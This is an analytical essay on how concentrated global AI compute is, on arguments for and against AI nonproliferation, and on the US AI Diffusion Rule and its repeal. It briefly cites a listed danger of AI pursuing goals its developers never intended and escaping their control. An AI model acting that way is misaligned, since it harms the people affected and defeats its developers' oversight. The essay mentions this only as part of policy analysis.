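Epoch's ownership data show which companies own the chips, but not in which countries those companies run them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data center projects in 123 countries, excluding the United States. In 2024 the researchers asked an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". They then checked the sources by hand and searched further where the tool had found nothing clear. Few projects disclose their chips, so the researchers used investment value as a rough substitute for compute.

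American companies operate 18% of these projects, which account for 48% of the investment value. Chinese companies operate 8% of the projects, with 5% of the value. Local companies confirmed as operators account for only 11% of the value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share is 27% of projects and 56% of the value.

Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which make up 36% of the total value. American companies' share of the total value would be 48% if they ran none of these projects and 84% if they ran all of them. Among projects with a known operator, their share of the value is about 75%. The dataset includes both existing and planned data centers, some of which may never open, and it ends in the third quarter of 2024.

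The dataset badly underreports China. It includes projects inside China, yet it attributes 0% of the value of AI projects to Chinese companies, which can't be right for a country with 22 AI cloud regions. Including projects inside China also affects the paper's statement that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value outside the United States. That figure adds the American 48% to the Chinese 5%, but some of the Chinese companies' projects are in China and so aren't foreign-run.

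The paper's best-known number is an estimate of how much of the world's compute American law could reach. It starts with a figure from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, that the United States hosts 54% of capacity. The other 46% is abroad, and American companies run 48% of that:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The result is about 76%, or up to 80% with the 56% figure for AI projects.

The calculation is correct, but it combines different measures. The 54% is a share of the capacity of hyperscale data centers, which store email and stream video as well as run AI. The 48% is a share of investment, some of it only planned, in a sample that also includes smaller projects. Multiplying the two assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of compute everywhere and that the 775 projects are typical of the world outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues call the result a rough initial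 estimate. They note that it may be too high because of the missing Chinese data, but the projects with no known operator could make it too low.

A version of the estimate with Epoch's figures gives some idea of how much this matters. Suppose the United States hosts 72% of AI compute and China hosts 10%, and that American companies run none of the compute in China and 48% of the remaining 18%. American law could then reach about 81% of AI compute. This estimate still mixes measures, though the shares by location at least refer to AI chips. It seems safe to conclude that American law could reach a large majority of AI compute, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

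A country's laws may also reach computing power that the country doesn't control. Richardson and colleagues point out that when governments make competing claims, the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) draws a similar distinction for the whole AI supply chain. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in that chain, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. In Vietnam, local companies are linked to one position, while the country hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither company links nor territorial links are enough to establish government control.

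The United States also has influence over the data centers outside the 76%. Every AI project in the Richardson dataset with information on its GPUs used American designs, so the US government could restrict the supply of new chips even where a local company runs the site.

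## How critics and supporters of nonproliferation use the evidence

Critics and supporters of AI nonproliferation mostly agree that a few countries and companies have most of the world's AI compute. Critics conclude that limits on its spread would deny everyone else access, while supporters conclude that limits are practical because they need to bind only a few parties. Few of these writers draw directly on the Oxford, UNCTAD or Epoch AI studies, and some steps in their arguments don't depend on those figures.

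### The critics' argument

Critics argue that because compute is concentrated, limits on its spread mostly restrict the countries that lack it. They say this keeps those countries dependent on others and subject to rules they did not write.

Claims that AI compute is concentrated often rest on a couple of numbers. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) reports that 32 countries have AI data centers and that Africa and Latin America together have 3% of AI compute. The 32 is almost certainly the New York Times's version of the Oxford count, which covers only chips that nine companies offered for rent at the end of 2024. The 3% must come from another source, since the Oxford team never measured capacity. For an argument about the future, a more useful figure from the Brookings article is that about 75% of the data center capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the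 United States.

The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* makes the argument much more fully. It relies on market shares (80% of training chips for Nvidia, and 65% of the cloud market for Amazon, Microsoft and Google combined), so linking it to the counts of chips by country is an inference. It argues that the market tends toward a few giant suppliers because training a leading model is very expensive, while serving one more user costs almost nothing. Washington then used buyers' dependence on these suppliers to restrict who could buy chips.

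The article draws on three political philosophers to explain why this might be unjust. Aaron James holds that trade must offer fair gains to all participants, so a rule aimed at China could still be unfair to developing countries if it puts them at a disadvantage in trade. Laura Valentini holds that coercive economic arrangements can be incompatible with equal respect for the people subject to them. Charles Beitz argues that economic interdependence creates duties of justice, which the article extends to compute as a resource that modern economies need. The figures on who has compute matter most to the argument based on Beitz. The argument based on Valentini would apply even if data centers were spread evenly, as long as one government could cut off the supply of chips.

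An obvious reply is that a limit constrains only a country that wants to exceed it. A ceiling of 50,000 AI chips takes nothing today from a country that has none, but it removes the option to exceed that number later. The value of that option depends on how likely the country is to use it. The loss may be small for Kenya for years, but it could be large for India or Malaysia. It could also start well before those two countries reach the ceiling, because investors look several years ahead when choosing where to build.

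Critics also object to who makes the rules. Brookings describes countries in the Global South as "rule-takers" and puts their share of AI governance frameworks at under 10%. *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025), written for an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, warns that gaps in infrastructure and technical capacity could marginalize these countries. But that warning is mainly about the split between American and European approaches to regulation, so it only indirectly supports the case against chip limits.

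Supporters of nonproliferation usually answer the charge of dependence by pointing out that people can use AI remotely, without living near the chips. Brookings cites a Microsoft estimate that 24.7% of the working-age population in the Global North used AI tools in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South. That gap is less than two to one, far smaller than any of the gaps in compute.

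Remote access to chips eases a shortage, but its users remain dependent because, as The Cairo Review points out, the companies that provide access can withdraw it. The article misstates the AI Diffusion Rule, however, when it says that companies needed authorization to make leading models available to users in certain countries. The rule controlled exports of the model files and put no new limits on apps or on the interfaces through which other software uses a model.

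Supporters also reply that poorer countries can share in AI's benefits without owning the hardware. The US government made this case when it issued the rule, citing better climate models, more productive drug companies and personalized tutors. But these were hopes, and the rule didn't require anyone to fulfill them. Ownership may also affect who profits. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect the countries that develop AI to capture most of the productivity gains, while automation erodes poorer countries' advantage in cheap labor. If a country lost an export industry as a result, access to a good chatbot wouldn't make up for it.

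### The supporters' argument

Supporters of nonproliferation also cite this concentration. They argue that if only a few states and companies can train the most advanced models, an agreement needs to bind only those few. Sastry and colleagues base a version of this argument on the concentrated supply chain, so it doesn't depend on where the chips end up.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites Epoch AI's figure for the American share of AI clusters and argues that democracies should build together to stay ahead of authoritarian states. It wants the United States to share the building work with its allies, but this would keep the lead within a larger group of countries and give those outside it little reason to feel fairly treated.

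The draft treaty on superintelligence would apply the same cap on the largest training runs to every country. One can infer from the chip figures that American and Chinese developers would be affected first and would have to give up the most, because the United States has roughly three quarters of the compute and China perhaps a tenth. A country with no large clusters would give up only the chance to build them later for training runs above the cap.

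Countries that are behind lose less under a common cap than under country quotas. If nobody may train beyond a certain size, the leaders cannot scale up further, and others can catch up as chips get cheaper. If officials keep raising quotas but always set them just below the leaders' level, nobody can catch up.

Supporters also rely on the premise that every country bears the risks. Abungu and colleagues give the most detailed argument for this, but they exclude China from the Global South, so their conclusions aren't really about China. They describe six dangers: economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation, the domination of local cultures, and mass death caused by AI that pursues goals its developers never intended. They expect weak courts, frequent armed conflict and high trust in technology to make several of these dangers worse in poorer countries.

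These dangers don't all call for the same policy. Economic decline and cultural domination come largely from AI being developed elsewhere, so denying chips to poor countries could make both worse. Deadlier wars are a better argument for denial, because Abungu and colleagues expect armed groups to get AI weapons from foreign sponsors and smugglers, and expect those weapons to get cheaper. Limits would help against AI that escapes its developers' control only if they applied to the companies building the most capable systems, since keeping chips out of Kenya would do nothing about a disaster that began in California.

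The paper recommends that governments appoint expert groups and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western states. It doesn't call for a cap or for export controls. It cites the first Oxford study only once, to say that a government trying to slow a dangerous model might find that the data centers running it are abroad. Supporters can fairly cite the paper as evidence that poorer countries have a stake in AI safety, but not that those countries should accept any particular limit.

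### If compute stops being the bottleneck

Both arguments depend on compute continuing to determine who can build powerful AI. A critique of the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers casts doubt on this. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Export controls on chips delay competitors, but they also reward anyone who finds a substitute. If freely available models a little behind the best ones are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the best chips won't prevent much.

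This would weaken the critics' case along with the supporters', since a country that doesn't need the newest chips loses little when it can't buy them. The article also argues that the value of AI is a matter of degree. Even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas year-old AI is only somewhat less useful than the latest. A hospital could do a great deal with it, though a company trying to sell a competing model probably could not.

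So far, the companies with the most at stake are betting that compute will remain scarce and valuable. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the largest American technology companies' spending on compute clusters at about $670 billion in 2026. This spending is good evidence about the race to build the most advanced models, but much weaker evidence about how much compute a terrorist group would need.

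### The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the best test of these arguments because it set explicit limits for nearly every country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then made exceptions that divided countries into three groups.

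The top group was the United States and 18 favored destinations: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom group was Macau and the countries under US arms embargo, including China, and existing restrictions on them continued. The middle group was everyone else, about 150 countries. None of the 18 is in Africa or Latin America, but the middle group also included countries outside the Global South, such as Switzerland, Israel and the European Union's other 17 members.

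Middle-tier countries could get chips in several ways. The rule measured chips by total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, and the approximate limits below are based on that score.

| Route to chips in a middle-tier country | Limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| One buyer, without a license | 1,700 a year |
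| All buyers using ordinary licenses | 50,000 in total for 2025 to 2027 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 100,000 |
| One company with "national" approval | 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| One company from the top group with "universal" approval | 7% of its worldwide AI compute |

The law firm Perkins Coie equates the basic country cap with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. According to Pilz and colleagues, Colossus, a cluster run by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025. A country's ordinary allowance for three years was therefore about a quarter of what one American company already had in a single cluster, and the doubled allowance would have been about half.

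The cap was also the same for every country in the group, whatever its population. India would have had one chip for about every 28,000 people and Luxembourg one for about every 14.

However, the cap of 50,000 chips was far more than most poor countries had or could afford. India has far more demand than most countries, yet Brookings puts its public pool, which gives start-ups and researchers subsidized access, at about 18,000 GPUs, a little over a third of the cap. The countries most likely to reach the cap were those planning large data centers.

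Chips deployed by companies with national or universal approval didn't count toward the country cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. This made the rule much looser than the figure of 50,000 suggests, but it also favored American owners, so a middle-tier country could have hosted a lot of compute while owning little of it. A hyperscaler with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in one middle-tier country, more than the combined limit for all buyers using ordinary licenses there. It would have had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States and no more than a quarter outside the top group.

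The rule also limited remote access. To buy chips under the main exception, companies in the top group had to promise not to rent customers from outside the group enough computing power to train the most advanced closed models. A Kenyan firm could still have used such a model online, or rented chips for smaller projects.

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security began counting exports against each country's cap, but most companies didn't have to comply until May 15. On May 13, the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told its officials not to enforce the rule. The announcement objected that the rule would have lowered dozens of countries to "second-tier status", which is close to what critics had said.

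The formal repeal came 18 months later, in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule removed the country caps and the controls on model files, and restored older license requirements for several groups of countries. It kept a provision that extends American export law to foreign-made chips bound for any country, so the US government still has the legal reach it would need to impose a new worldwide limit.

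License requirements for Malaysia and four other countries, and limits on data centers that serve Chinese companies, have replaced the quotas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) allows the Commerce Secretary to add countries to the five. Under it, states that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and other penalties. Most of the old middle tier is better off without the quotas, but the five countries now depend on the judgment of American officials, which is harder to plan around than a published quota.

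Meanwhile, the United States loosened one part of its policy toward China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse certain chips to Chinese buyers, and officials now decide case by case. The bureau names Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, among the chips that may qualify. So the burden of American limits isn't always proportional to the threat they are supposed to address.

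### Whether controls caused the gap

Outside China, the compute divide existed before export controls and also affects countries free of them, so the controls did not create it. The Oxford team found no AI regions in most of Africa and Latin America in October 2023, 15 months before the US government announced country caps. The government never enforced the caps, and the American share of new compute still seems to have grown after the caps were dropped.

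The favored countries are an even better comparison. Australia, Italy and South Korea were all in the top group, yet Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found no major AI chip cluster publicly known to be operating in any of them. They attribute this mostly to electricity. Using a financial model, they estimate that a one-year delay in starting up would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million, over 5% of its lifetime value. Doubling its electricity price would cost less. Germany has had free access to chips, but it ranks last in their analysis because projects there wait longest for permits and grid connections.

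Poorer countries face many of the same obstacles, usually with less money and fewer engineers to overcome them. The Cairo Review also treats market concentration as something Washington exploited rather than created. The claim that controls caused the gap is therefore weak for most of the world. China is different because it has faced controls since 2022 and has the money and expertise to buy many more chips.

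Critics have a much stronger case that controls could preserve the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security designed its quotas to keep nationally approved companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need. Licensing can also do harm without a quota. A data center's owner loses about as much when a license delays it by a year as when electricity does, and investors may choose another country.

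The caps never applied, so there is no direct evidence of how large these effects would be. Companies may also have changed their plans between January and May 2025 because they expected the caps to apply.

### How the verdict depends on the form of nonproliferation

The critics' argument is strongest against limits that differ by country. The strictness of these limits depends on a country's relations with Washington, and the country with the most compute remains free to keep building. The government that sets them is also not accountable to anyone abroad. It could defend them as necessary to keep chips from China, but that argument would justify controls on resale much more easily than a ceiling on how much compute Indian companies may use at home.

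Denying AI to rogue actors is easier to defend, since people in poor countries are among the most likely victims of armed groups with better weapons. But officials tend to identify rogue actors by country. Perkins Coie's list of the bottom group in 2025 includes the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan, some of the poorest countries in the world. A hospital in Kinshasa would have faced the same presumption of refusal as a Chinese weapons laboratory. The concentration of compute doesn't justify treating them alike. If anything, it makes exceptions for small civilian buyers safer, because a few hundred chips are far fewer than a leading developer uses.

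A common cap fits the supporters' argument best, because the countries with the most compute would give up the most. Those countries would still have an unfair head start from the models they trained before the cutoff. Sharing access to those models would reduce the unfairness, but countries without such models would then depend on the leading countries to keep access open.
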